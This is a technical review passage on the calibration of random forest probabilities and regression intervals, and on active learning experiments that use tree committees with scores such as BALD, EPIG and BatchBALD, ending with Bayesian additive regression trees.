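Early studies measured calibration only for the average of the trees' outputs. According to Olson and Wyner's *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison of classifiers found that forest probabilities are typically uncalibrated, but among the best after recalibration. In 2008 Boström compared forests whose trees vote for one class with forests whose trees output class fractions. Shaker and Hüllermeier report that the voting forests had better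 Brier scores, while averaging fractions gave higher accuracy but pulled the probabilities towards equal shares for all classes. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) lists Boström's favourable assessment of forests alongside two later studies that found room for improvement.

### Why averaging pulls probabilities away from 0 and 1

If an input is certain to be class 1, a tree's error can only lower the forest's probability for that class. If one tree in ten wrongly votes for class 0, the probability falls to 0.9, and the other trees can't offset the error because their probabilities can't exceed 1. Errors likewise raise the probability of class 1 when the input is certain to be class 0. In the earlier four-label example, 26% of the trees vote for class 1 at an input where every rule that fits the labels predicts class 0.

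Olson and Wyner explain how large the effect is by treating the forest's weighted average of nearby labels as a kernel estimate. Let K(x, xᵢ) be the fraction of trees in which training example i shares a leaf with x. The forest's probability is then approximately

p̂(x) ≈ Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

with equality if the leaves all have the same size. The number of features searched at each split controls how tightly the weight concentrates around x, much as the bandwidth does in ordinary kernel regression.

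One demonstration uses 1,000 simulated examples with 50 features, of which only the first matters. The probability of class 1 is 0.3 if that feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considers 30 features per split produces probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7. A forest that considers one random feature per split produces probabilities closer to 0.5, because its leaves mix examples from both sides of zero. If a share w of the weight comes from the wrong side, the estimate for a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.7 − 0.4w, or 0.54 for w = 0.4. Both forests misclassify 30% of cases, the lowest rate possible, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

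*Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) likewise notes that searching more features makes the trees more alike, and the forest's predictions move closer to 0 and 1. Tuning does not necessarily find the best compromise, because it usually maximizes the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024), optimizing the AUC worsened a classification forest's calibration on test data but seemed to improve that of a regression forest trained on the same kind of labels.

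Forest probabilities can also be too extreme. If five neighbours have equal weight and their labels are independent and equally likely to be either class, the forest's probability has a standard deviation of 0.22 around the true 0.5, so values such as 0.2 and 0.8 are common. Shaker and Hüllermeier found this overconfidence in simulations with two heavily overlapping classes and two features, and growing five times as many trees did not fix it. The overconfidence decreased with more features, which they attribute to greater diversity among the trees. The direction of the error depends on whether the forest averages over neighbours that are too different from x or over too few neighbours.

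### Near-perfect probabilities on the training data

Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, began with a puzzle from ovarian cancer diagnosis. A forest had separated five tumour types almost perfectly on its training data, an apparent sign of severe overfitting, yet it did as well as rival models on new patients. They compared forests with multinomial logistic regression on three clinical datasets. Their measure of discrimination takes one random patient from each class and gives the chance that the model correctly identifies the patient from a randomly chosen class:

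| Task | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumour type | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Outcome of brain injury | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Type of stroke | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Heat maps of the predicted probabilities showed peaks around individual training cases. Where many cases of a class lay close together, the peaks merged into a plateau, and the high probabilities there also held for new patients. Peaks around isolated cases did not generalize in this way, since new cases of that class tended to fall outside them.

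The bootstrap explains most of the gap between training and test results. About 63% of the trees contain any given training example, and a fully grown tree returns that example's own label. If a share q of the remaining trees also votes for the right class, the forest gives the example's own class a probability of

0.63 + 0.37q

With two classes and no duplicate inputs, a fully grown tree correctly classifies every training example in its bootstrap sample. In a large forest, each example is in the samples of at least 63% of the trees, so every positive example scores at least 0.63 and every negative one at most 0.37, even if the other trees are always wrong. The training AUC is therefore 1 even if the labels are pure noise. Only an example's out-of-bag trees, which did not see it in training, provide a fair test. *Storms prediction* (2008) reports an almost perfect ROC curve when the whole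 forest scored its training set and a much worse one with out-of-bag predictions.

Barreñada and colleagues then simulated 192 scenarios, each with 1,000 training sets of 200 or 4,000 examples. They grew 500 trees per forest, with a minimum node size of 2 or 20. The median training AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in most scenarios, while the median test AUC was typically only 0.025 below the best achievable value, and at most 0.13 below it. They measured calibration by regressing the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Median training slopes were always above 1, as the formula implies, because every training example with a prediction of 0.63 or more is positive. Across scenarios, training and test slopes were almost uncorrelated (−0.11), so calibration on the training set does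 not predict calibration on new data.

Barreñada and colleagues found that larger nodes raised both the AUC and the calibration slope on test data. They conclude that the common advice to grow trees fully is wrong for estimating probabilities. Their small training sets had 200 examples, which is more than many active learning projects label.

### Coverage of regression intervals

Each prediction of a regression forest can be given an interval, for example the forest's mean plus or minus 1.64 times the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. If the errors are Gaussian with that standard deviation, the interval should contain 90% of new outcomes. The interval's coverage is the share of outcomes it actually contains.

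Good coverage can mislead in the same way as good class probabilities. In the earlier flat region with noise variance 1, 20 neighbours share the weight and every leaf holds one example, so the expected between-tree variance is 0.95. A new outcome differs from the forest's prediction with variance 1.05, of which 1 comes from noise and 0.05 from the forest. A nominal 90% interval built from the trees' spread covers about 88% of outcomes, because the spread mostly measures noise. An interval built from the forest's own variance of 0.05 would cover only 28%, although that is the variance more labels could reduce.

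Palmer and colleagues examined bootstrap ensembles in materials research in 2022. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that the raw variance of such an ensemble is often miscalibrated and becomes much more useful after calibration. The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one constant fitted to held-out errors.

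The 2026 study shows how large the error can be. It predicts Curie temperatures, above which a ferromagnet loses its magnetism, from chemical composition. The researchers trained 100 forests of 50 trees each on bootstrap samples and read the spread between the forests as epistemic uncertainty. They compared this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian regression method, and with a neural network that randomly switches off units during prediction and also estimates noise. Each test used 30% of the data, and the figures are averages over ten random splits:

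| Uncertainty estimate | Root mean squared error | Average stated standard deviation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 123 K | 159 K | 0.099 |
| Bagged forests | 125 K | 45 K | 0.254 |
| Neural network, total | 156 K | 123 K | 0.039 |
| Neural network, epistemic part only | 156 K | 36 K | 0.256 |

The calibration error is the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all confidence levels. The forests predicted about as accurately as the Gaussian process, but their typical error was 2.8 times their predicted standard deviation. For Gaussian errors and intervals of equal width, that ratio alone would produce a calibration error of about 0.28, close to the measured 0.254. Multiplying the forests' standard deviations by a single factor might therefore correct most of the calibration error.

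This result is weaker evidence against the forests than it looks, because outcomes include noise and bias, which an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone should not be expected to cover. The epistemic part of the neural network's uncertainty failed the same test just as badly. The test also used the spread between whole forests, not between individual trees. Each forest had already averaged 50 trees, which removes most of the disagreement that BALD and between-tree spread measure. The spread between forests is therefore closer to the forest's own variance.

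### Whether uncertainty ranks the errors

Active learning depends more on ranking candidates by uncertainty than on getting the interval widths right. To test the ranking, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues drew confidence curves. They sorted the test predictions by stated uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain ones step by step, and plotted the average error of the rest. A falling curve means that the more uncertain predictions were also less accurate. On Curie temperatures, the bagged forests had the steepest curve despite their poor coverage. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number would change the coverage but not the curve.

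The researchers repeated the test on about 1,500 measurements of neodymium magnets. The forests' curves fell only slightly for magnetization and more clearly for the anisotropy field, a measure of resistance to reorienting the magnetization. The Gaussian process predicted both properties more accurately, but its curves rose, so its most confident predictions were its least accurate. The data contain about 300 compositions, each measured at five temperatures. A random split of the measurements would put most compositions in both the training and test sets, making the test easier than ranking alloys that nobody has made.

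The equivalent for classification is the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the percentage of test cases on which the classifier abstains. Shaker and Hüllermeier used it in 2020 to evaluate uncertainty from forests of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. They compared entropy-based measures, including the mutual information used in BALD, with likelihood-based measures, which use the label counts within each leaf. Both approaches give an epistemic and an aleatoric value. In the likelihood approach, the aleatoric value is one minus the support of the better-supported class.

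The comparison model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Each test case was passed through it 50 times, with different connections switched off each time, and the 50 outputs were used in place of the trees' predictions.

All the curves rose as the classifiers abstained more often. The two approaches showed no systematic difference. Abstaining worked with both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the forests did about as well as the network. The paper shows curves for two medical datasets, with 267 and 768 examples, and reports very similar results on others. These results support using forests as a practical alternative to neural networks for deciding when to abstain.

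The experiment cannot show that the epistemic measure identifies informative labels, because accuracy rises with abstention under any measure that predicts errors. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on 80% of the cases, and the labels of the remaining 20% are coin tosses. Its accuracy is 86%. Abstaining on the coin tosses raises it to 95%, so a purely aleatoric measure produces an excellent curve. In active learning, the same measure would query only the coin-toss cases, whose random labels would not improve the classifier.

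Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that data normally contain no true uncertainty values to compare estimates with, so they tested how useful the estimates were for deciding when to abstain from predicting. For aleatoric uncertainty, repeated measurements at one input can at least show how much the label varies. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the labels the learner was trained on and the hypotheses available to it, so a dataset cannot record it. Even in a simulation with known probabilities, the analyst observes only the forest's error, and a forest with no relevant training data for an input can still give an accurate estimate by luck. A more direct test would add the input's label to the training set, retrain the forest and measure how much its predictions improve.

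### Recalibrating the output

Recalibration passes the forest's probability through a function fitted to labels that the forest has not trained on. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ap + b)))

Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function, which can follow any shape but needs more data. Venn–Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new example labelled 0 and once labelled 1, and combines the two results. Boström's method moves the leading class's probability p a fraction r of the way to 1, giving r + (1 − r)p. With r = 0.5, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.85.

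In their 2025 study, Shaker and Hüllermeier compared such methods on 30 datasets with between 130 and 14,980 examples. They included three forests without recalibration: scikit-learn's default, the same forest with 500 trees, and a forest of 100 trees with tuned depth, leaf size and other settings. Average results, where lower is better throughout, were:

| Method | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error |
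|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| 500 trees | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned forest | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |

No method is best on every measure. Isotonic regression does badly on log loss, probably because its steps can reach exactly 0 or 1, where a single contrary label adds an extremely large penalty. One dataset of EEG recordings worsens the tuned forest's average Brier score, because tuning raised the score on it from 0.07 to 0.20. Without that dataset, the tuned forest would have the lowest average in the table. In the journal version, Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a well-tuned forest matches or outperforms the best recalibration methods, and that depth is the most important setting.

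Recalibration needs extra labels, which is a serious drawback in active learning. In a simulation, Shaker and Hüllermeier gave the recalibration methods as many extra labels as the forest had for training, but none came as close to the true probabilities as the tuned forest. Recalibrating on out-of-bag predictions avoids setting labels aside, and on the 30 datasets it improved almost every recalibration method compared with using a separate calibration set.

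Out-of-bag estimates are less reliable at the start of a project. *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error* (Janitza and Hornung, 2018) reports that they exaggerate the error most when classes are balanced, examples are few and features are many. For instance, with five labelled examples in each of two classes, a tree that was not trained on a particular example draws its sample from the four others in that class and the five in the other class, which biases it slightly towards the wrong class.

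Queried labels are also an unrepresentative sample of the pool. If the learner queries mostly near a class boundary, a rare class can look common. A similar problem arises when an analyst deliberately discards most of a common class before training. If the analyst keeps a fraction β of it, the standard correction turns a predicted probability p for the rare class into

βp / (1 − (1 − β)p)

With β = 0.03, the correction changes two predictions of 0.5 to 0.03 each, but it changes predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.003 and 0.21. Both pairs average 0.5 before correction, but afterward the second pair's average is almost four times as high as the first's. This is why *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* finds that the estimated frequency of the rare class after correction can rise with the number of features searched at each split.

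For regression, conformal prediction produces intervals with a chosen minimum average coverage without assuming Gaussian errors. The user computes the absolute errors on held-out examples and uses one of the largest as the half-width of every interval. With 19 held-out examples, the 18th smallest error gives at least 90% coverage on average if new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. With fewer than nine, no finite interval has that guarantee. Dividing each error by the spread of the trees' predictions before choosing one, then multiplying the chosen value by the spread for each new example, makes the intervals wider where the trees disagree more. Examples chosen by an acquisition score don't come from the same distribution as new ones, so the user would need a separate random sample.

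### What recalibration leaves unchanged

All these corrections apply to the forest's averaged output or its intervals, but BALD and EPIG depend on the separate trees. In the earlier four-tree example, the forest predicts 0.5 at both x1 and x2, so any recalibration function maps them to the same value, even though only x1 is informative about the target. Reliability curves and Brier scores cannot show this difference either, because they use only the average.

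Substituting a recalibrated average into the BALD formula can produce a negative score, which is impossible for a mutual information. If every tree gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, the trees agree completely and BALD is 0. If recalibration then raises the average to 0.9, its entropy falls to 0.47 bits while the trees' average entropy stays at 0.81 bits, so the score becomes −0.34 bits.

Recalibrating each tree separately would keep the formula consistent, but Shaker and Hüllermeier cite two 2021 studies in which calibrating the members of an ensemble before averaging made the final probabilities worse, sometimes worse than with no calibration. One reason is that the average of calibrated but differing predictions tends to be underconfident, because averaging doesn't account for the extra evidence in their agreement.

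Changing the depth and leaf size changes the trees' votes, and so changes BALD and EPIG. But if the user tunes these settings by Brier score, the choice depends only on the trees' average vote. At the seed setting where 1,000 of 2,000 seeds sprouted, a large forest with one example per leaf and another with 100 can both predict about 0.5 and have nearly the same Brier score, even though their BALD scores can differ more than a hundredfold.

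## Active learning experiments with forests as the model

Researchers usually test active learning on a fully labeled dataset. They hide the pool's labels, reveal each one when the learner queries it, and measure the model's accuracy on separate test examples after every round. The baseline is a learner that queries at random. If trees are adequate substitutes for posterior samples, queries chosen by scores computed from the trees should beat that baseline. In published experiments they often do, but the outcome depends heavily on the score, how the learner selects each batch, and what the pool contains.

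### EPIG and BALD with default forests

Bickford Smith and colleagues included forests in their 2023 experiments to show that EPIG works with an off-the-shelf model. They used scikit-learn's default classifier on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Features | Classes | Labels at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Telescope readings | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 36 | 6 | 12 |
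| Vowels | Speech recordings | 10 | 11 | 22 |

The researchers ran random choice, BALD and EPIG 20 times each, starting with two random examples per class and continuing up to 300 labels. They plot the accuracies as curves without giving numbers, and conclude that EPIG was convincingly better than BALD in some cases and matched it in others. The same was true of a neural network on the same data.

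The paper doesn't mention smoothing the trees' probabilities, and default trees output plain class fractions, so "BALD" in this experiment was the entropy of the votes. The group's 2024 paper confirms this reading by omitting entropy sampling on the grounds that it is equivalent to BALD with a random forest.

If EPIG does better than vote entropy with the same forest, the way trees vote together at different inputs must contain useful information that the vote shares lack. EPIG was also competitive on Vowels, despite its bias towards scattered votes when there are only 100 trees for 11 classes.

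The evidence from Magic is weaker because EPIG had extra information there. The second class makes up 35% of the dataset but, according to the dataset's documentation, is the majority in reality. The researchers assumed a share of 75% and built the test set to match. They also gave EPIG unlabelled target inputs with those proportions, which random choice and BALD could not use.

The change in proportions greatly affects accuracy. Going from 35% to 75% multiplies the odds of the second class by about 5.6. A forest that had learned the pool perfectly would therefore choose the wrong class wherever it gave the second class a probability between 0.15 and 0.5. Any method that queried more examples of that class would shift the votes in the right direction, even if it was no better than chance at finding informative examples. Satellite and Vowels do not have this problem because their pool and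 test distributions match.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty in a single tree

Vote entropy includes noise in the labels, and theory suggests that this wastes queries. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, tested the cost of such waste with single decision trees. They measured both kinds of uncertainty from the label counts in a leaf, using the same approach that Shaker and Hüllermeier later applied to forests. Three leaves with evenly mixed labels show what the measure adds:

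| Labels in the leaf | Entropy of the prediction | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each class | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 of each class | 1 bit | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50 of each class | 1 bit | 0.18 | 0.82 |

All three leaves predict 0.5, so entropy sampling scores them equally. The epistemic measure scores the first leaf highest because it has only two labels, so its true class rate is still almost completely uncertain.

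The experiment used eight two-class datasets of 197 to 1,372 examples. In each of ten splits, 10% of the examples were labeled at the start, 80% formed the pool and 10% formed the test set. The learner could query up to 30% of the dataset. To save computation, it considered only a random tenth of the pool in each round, or about 16 candidates for the smallest dataset.

Querying by epistemic uncertainty gave the highest accuracy and querying by aleatoric uncertainty gave the lowest, with random choice and ordinary uncertainty sampling in between. Nguyen and colleagues describe the gain over ordinary uncertainty sampling as consistent but not huge. They found the same ranking with a classifier that averages the labels within a fixed distance of the input. With logistic regression, epistemic and ordinary uncertainty sampling performed about equally. They attribute this to the linear model's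 strong assumptions, which make its epistemic uncertainty disappear quickly.

The aleatoric rule did worse than random choice. It favors well-sampled leaves with mixed labels, where another label changes little. A default forest's vote entropy is also high in such leaves. The experiment supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but it used no committee, so it does not show that disagreement between trees separates them. The measure also stops being useful when each leaf holds only one example. Hüllermeier, Nguyen and Shaker later compared several uncertainty measures in active learning, including credal ones, which use sets of probability distributions.

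### Forests on features from a pretrained network

Decision trees work poorly on raw pixels because a test on one pixel reveals little about what an image shows. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore used their encoder, a network trained on unlabelled images, to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers. They used labels only to train the prediction head, which takes those numbers as inputs. The head was a random forest with scikit-learn's default settings for three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), dSprites (simple shapes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

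Runs again started with two labels per class and continued to 300 labels, with 20 random seeds. EPIG consistently beat random choice, including in cases where BALD did not. EPIG also outperformed four methods that ignore the forest's uncertainty and choose images to cover or represent the pool.

On MNIST, the researchers then varied both parts of the model. One encoder used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The alternative head was a small neural network with an approximate Bayesian posterior. Forests therefore appeared in two of the four combinations:

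| Encoder | Head | BALD against random choice | EPIG against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Forest | better | better |
| SimCLR | Neural network | better | better |
| VAE | Forest | no convincing gain | better |
| VAE | Neural network | no convincing gain | better |

BALD's failures depended on the encoder and occurred with both heads, so trees cannot be the main cause. One possible reason is that a VAE must encode details such as stroke thickness and slant to reconstruct the image. Hypotheses can disagree about digits that are unusual in these respects, but resolving that disagreement, which EPIG discounts, may do little to improve predictions for ordinary digits.

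The scores assume a Bayesian update after every label, but regrowing a forest is not a Bayesian update. EPIG's success with forest heads suggests that it can work well even when the actual update differs considerably from a Bayesian one.

The forest also kept the computation manageable. A round with EPIG took 17 seconds on MNIST, 16 seconds on dSprites and 29 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 seconds, over four minutes and 42 minutes for a neural network trained only on labelled data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the forest predicted poorly, and the researchers replaced it with a neural network.

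### Filling large batches for regression

Kirsch tested his covariance kernel on 15 regression datasets, with pools of about 31,000 to 199,000 inputs. The first model was scikit-learn's default regression forest, with its 100 trees as the committee. Seven methods used the trees' predictions and differed in how they chose a batch.

The results are averages of log errors over the datasets and at least five runs. Treating them as natural logarithms, they convert to the following differences from random choice:

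| Method | How it fills a batch | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | takes the highest individual scores | 18% higher | 34% higher |
| BatchBALD | maximizes the joint information score | 9% lower | 7% higher |
| Core-Set | takes the input farthest from those already chosen | 9% lower | 7% higher |
| ACS-FW | seeks a batch that can stand in for the whole pool | 1% lower | 1% higher |
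| LCMD | takes the farthest input from the largest cluster | 13% lower | 5% lower |
| BADGE | draws inputs at random, favouring distant ones | 16% lower | 10% lower |
| BAIT | minimizes the variance that remains across the pool | 17% lower | 6% lower |

Distances here come from the kernel, so two inputs are far apart if the trees' predictions for them differ in different ways.

Every method except BALD beat random choice on root mean squared error, though ACS-FW barely did. BALD and BatchBALD use the same trees and the same measure of disagreement, but BALD raised the error by 18% while BatchBALD lowered it by 9%. The trees' predictions therefore contained useful information, and much of BALD's failure came from filling batches with similar inputs.

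Only BAIT, BADGE and LCMD also reduced the mean absolute error. Squared error gives large errors more weight, and BatchBALD cut the largest test error by about 17% while making the typical error slightly worse. This fits the mathematical analysis, which shows that the spread between trees is highest where the function is steep and labels are sparse. Querying there prevents the worst errors but leaves fewer labels for ordinary inputs. A user who wants good typical predictions could reasonably prefer random selection to BatchBALD.

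BAIT achieved the lowest root mean squared error, which also parallels EPIG's result in classification. Both methods score a label by how much information it gives about other inputs.

### Ten forests in place of a hundred trees

The spread between trees mostly reflects variation that averaging removes, so whole forests might seem to make a better committee. Kirsch tried ten forests of 100 trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. He also tried a "virtual ensemble" of up to 20 members taken from a single gradient-boosted model. The next table gives the root mean squared error relative to random choice with the same model:

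| Method | 100 trees | 10 forests | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 18% higher | 17% higher | 14% higher |
| BatchBALD | 9% lower | 1% higher | 9% higher |
| Core-Set | 9% lower | 9% lower | 4% lower |
| ACS-FW | 1% lower | 22% higher | 20% higher |
| LCMD | 13% lower | 15% lower | 7% lower |
| BADGE | 16% lower | 15% lower | 8% lower |
| BAIT | 17% lower | 1% lower | 10% higher |

For the two alternative committees, Kirsch names only LCMD and BADGE in the main text as better than random choice, but a figure caption also lists Core-Set, and the numbers support including it.

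Kirsch suggests that separate forests disagree less than the trees within one forest, and that this makes the queries worse. The same explanation could apply to the boosted model, whose members share many of their trees. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Core-Set, LCMD and BADGE gained about as much from ten forests as from 100 trees, while BatchBALD, BAIT and ACS-FW did worse with the ten forests.

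The number of members could also explain the result. A kernel from ten forests has rank at most 9, compared with 99 for a hundred trees. After nine well-chosen inputs, a joint information score differs little among the remaining candidates. Methods that spread out a batch can still choose among them, because distances between inputs remain informative even in nine dimensions. The experiment changed both the kind and the number of members, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing ten forests with ten trees would do so.

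Kirsch's test of committee size supports the view that larger committees help. Adding trees improved nearly every method, though LCMD improved at first and then got worse. Random selection also improved, because larger forests predict better, but its gain was comparatively small, so most of the benefit came from better queries. Increasing the virtual ensemble from 5 to 160 members gave no such benefit, perhaps because the extra members contributed little that was new.

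He also varied the batch size, up to 4,096 inputs. Results generally became worse as batches grew, whichever method selected the inputs. This is expected, because a larger batch means selecting more inputs before the forest can learn from any of their labels.

The choice of model had a larger effect than many of these refinements. The boosted model trained on randomly chosen points had a slightly lower error than the forest with its best batch method, although it also used a validation set to decide when to stop adding trees. Neural networks trained on randomly chosen points had an error about 22% lower than the best forest result. The datasets were large and the experiments used thousands of labels, which favours models that keep improving with more data.

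### Forests among other learners

*ALPBench* (Margraf, Wever and colleagues, 2024) compared combinations of models and query strategies on a much wider range of tables: 86 classification datasets, 48 of them with two classes. It paired eight learners with nine strategies and ran each of the 72 combinations with ten random seeds. The most important learners to compare with the forest are CatBoost, a gradient boosting library, and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to predict directly from a small labelled table.

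The number of labels depended on the number of classes. With two classes, the small setting started from 10 labels and added 10 per round for 20 rounds, and the large setting used 40 instead of 10. Learners mostly kept their default settings and had at most 180 seconds to train in each round. TabPFN could train on at most 1,000 examples, so it received a random subset when there were more.

For each dataset, the researchers found the best combination of model and strategy and noted which others were statistically indistinguishable from it. Forests, CatBoost and TabPFN appeared most often among these leaders. The strongest combinations usually paired one of them with a strategy based on the model's uncertainty. When the researchers counted only outright winners, they singled out CatBoost and TabPFN, which suggests that forests often came close to the best result without achieving it.

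The count favors combinations with variable results. With ten runs, such a combination can be "not significantly different" from the winner even if its average accuracy is clearly lower. Accuracies varied partly for reasons unrelated to the queries, because each seed also changed the split between training and test data.

The nine strategies included entropy sampling, margin sampling and PowBALD, a noisy version of BALD. Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest gap between the predicted probabilities of its two most likely classes. PowBALD adds random noise to the scores so that a batch contains less repetition. The paper defines BALD for the members of an ensemble but does not specify how the ensemble was formed for each learner.

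Nguyen and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that entropy and margin give the same ranking when there are only two classes. BALD from a default forest also ranks by entropy. On the 48 datasets with two classes, entropy sampling, margin sampling and plain BALD would therefore choose the same examples from such a forest, apart from ties. If PowBALD used the forest's trees, any difference from entropy sampling on these datasets came from the added noise.

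Margraf and colleagues also compared the strategies for six of the learners, but the forest was not among them, so their published results place forests near the top without showing which strategy suits them best. For the leading learners in general, strategies based on uncertainty did better in the large setting, while choosing varied examples was more competitive in the small one. They suggest starting with variety and switching to uncertainty later, when the model has enough labels to make its uncertainty useful.

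In these experiments, the choice of learner mattered more than the choice of queries. On one dataset, every query strategy did at least as well with TabPFN as the best one did with XGBoost, a boosting library. On some datasets, accuracy fell as labels were added, even for one of the strong tree ensembles. A user with little time would probably gain more from comparing two or three models than from refining the acquisition score of one.

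### Confounds in the comparisons

In most of these experiments, the same forest chooses which points to label and makes the final predictions, so a change to the forest can improve accuracy through either role. Larger leaves, for instance, may raise accuracy by producing better queries or just by averaging out noise in the predictions. Training each version of the forest on randomly chosen points, as Kirsch did for different numbers of trees, gives an estimate of the second effect. A stricter test would let several committees choose points and train the same fixed model on each resulting labelled set.

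Even that test would depend on the fixed model, because labels that help one learner may not help another. In the small setting with more than two classes, Margraf and colleagues found that random choice beat most other strategies on about a third of the datasets when the learner was a support vector machine, but not when it was CatBoost or TabPFN. So a result for one learner is weak evidence of whether a forest's queries would help a chemist who later trains a neural network on the same measurements.

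The pool matters as much as the learner. People who build standard research datasets remove irrelevant examples and often balance the classes. Random selection therefore draws from almost the same distribution as the test set, which makes it hard to beat. In one of their 2024 experiments, Bickford Smith and colleagues left irrelevant examples in the pool. The forest had to distinguish only the digits 1 and 7, or only cats and dogs, but the pool contained all ten classes, with the remaining eight labelled "other".

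In a pool where one in five examples belongs to a relevant class, 300 random queries find about 60 relevant examples. BALD and EPIG both beat random selection by especially large margins in this setting. Real pools often contain many irrelevant examples, so tests on datasets without them may understate the value of active learning with forests.

Larger pools can also make an acquisition score less effective. In a 2023 simulation with two features, Bickford Smith and colleagues increased the pool from 100 to 100,000 inputs. The accuracy of the model trained on BALD's selections fell steadily, because larger pools contain more remote inputs and BALD scored them highly. The model was a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases with distance from the data. The disagreement among a forest's trees stays constant beyond the outermost thresholds. This is a flawed measure of uncertainty, but it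 might let the forest avoid the failure, because remote inputs would not automatically have the highest scores.

Inferring good uncertainty estimates from good accuracy has a similar problem. In the 2024 ImageNet experiment, 747 of the 1,000 original classes belonged to "other", but the test set contained few such images. Random selection used about three quarters of its labels on "other" images, while BALD and EPIG both favoured the classes that mattered. A simple rule that avoided images predicted to be "other" might have achieved part of their gain without measuring information. The model was a neural network, but a forest that has to pick out cats and dogs could benefit in the same way.

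Labels in these image collections are also nearly free of noise, since almost anyone can tell a 1 from a 7. Vote entropy does the least harm under these conditions. A medical dataset in which patients with identical features have different outcomes would be a harder test. Margraf and colleagues use more varied tabular datasets, but they do not report results separately for noisy and clean ones.

The experiments with forests also kept scikit-learn's default of one example per leaf, or used the default settings in general, so they don't show whether larger leaves would improve the queries, even though leaf size has a large effect on BALD. A simple experiment would be to vary leaf size on both clean and noisy datasets, with random choice as a baseline at each setting.

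## Experiments that replace the forest with other tree models

The trees of a random forest disagree partly for reasons unrelated to what a new label could teach. Each tree's bootstrap sample omits some labelled examples, and a leaf with a single example reproduces the noise in that example's label. Several research groups have kept decision trees but built the committee in another way. If better-founded committees chose much better examples to label, that would suggest that the lack of a real posterior harms the ordinary forest's queries. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few of the groups also tested an ordinary forest in the same active learning experiment.

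### A posterior over sums of trees

Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, present a full Bayesian model called Bayesian additive regression trees. Its prediction is the sum of m small trees, 200 by default, and each label equals that sum plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The prior has three parts:

- **Tree shape.** A node at depth d splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)². The root therefore splits with probability 0.95 and each of its children with probability 0.24, so 55% of trees have exactly two leaves.
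- **Leaf values.** After rescaling the labels to run from −0.5 to 0.5, each leaf value has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25/√m. The sum of m trees then has a standard deviation of 0.25, which puts 95% of the prior probability within the range of the observed labels.
- **Noise.** The prior for σ is based on a rough overestimate, such as the error of a linear regression.

The posterior is too complicated to draw from directly. Chipman and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that makes a long series of small random changes to a model. Its acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits models in proportion to their posterior probability. One pass works as follows:

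1. Take one tree out of the sum and calculate what the other 199 leave unexplained.
2. Propose a change to that tree, such as splitting a leaf, removing a split or altering a test. Accept or reject the change according to the prior and how well the new tree explains the remainder.
3. Draw new leaf values for the tree, then repeat these steps for the other trees.
4. Draw a new value of σ.

The 200 trees at the end of a pass together form one posterior sample, so a committee for active learning would consist of many such sets, each predicting with the sum of its trees. Individual trees would be useless as committee members because each one, like a boosted tree, explains only a small part of the label.

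This model separates uncertainty about the function from noise in the labels. The spread of the sums at an input measures the uncertainty and σ² measures the noise, so the model supplies both k and σ² for the Gaussian information score ½ log(1 + k/σ²). A forest of fully grown trees cannot supply both.

In a simulation with 100 examples and noise variance 1, Chipman and colleagues checked how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true function. Over more than 200 repetitions, the intervals contained it on average 87% of the time at the training inputs and 93% at new ones. This is a harder test than checking whether intervals contain new outcomes, which a forest can pass because its spread measures noise.

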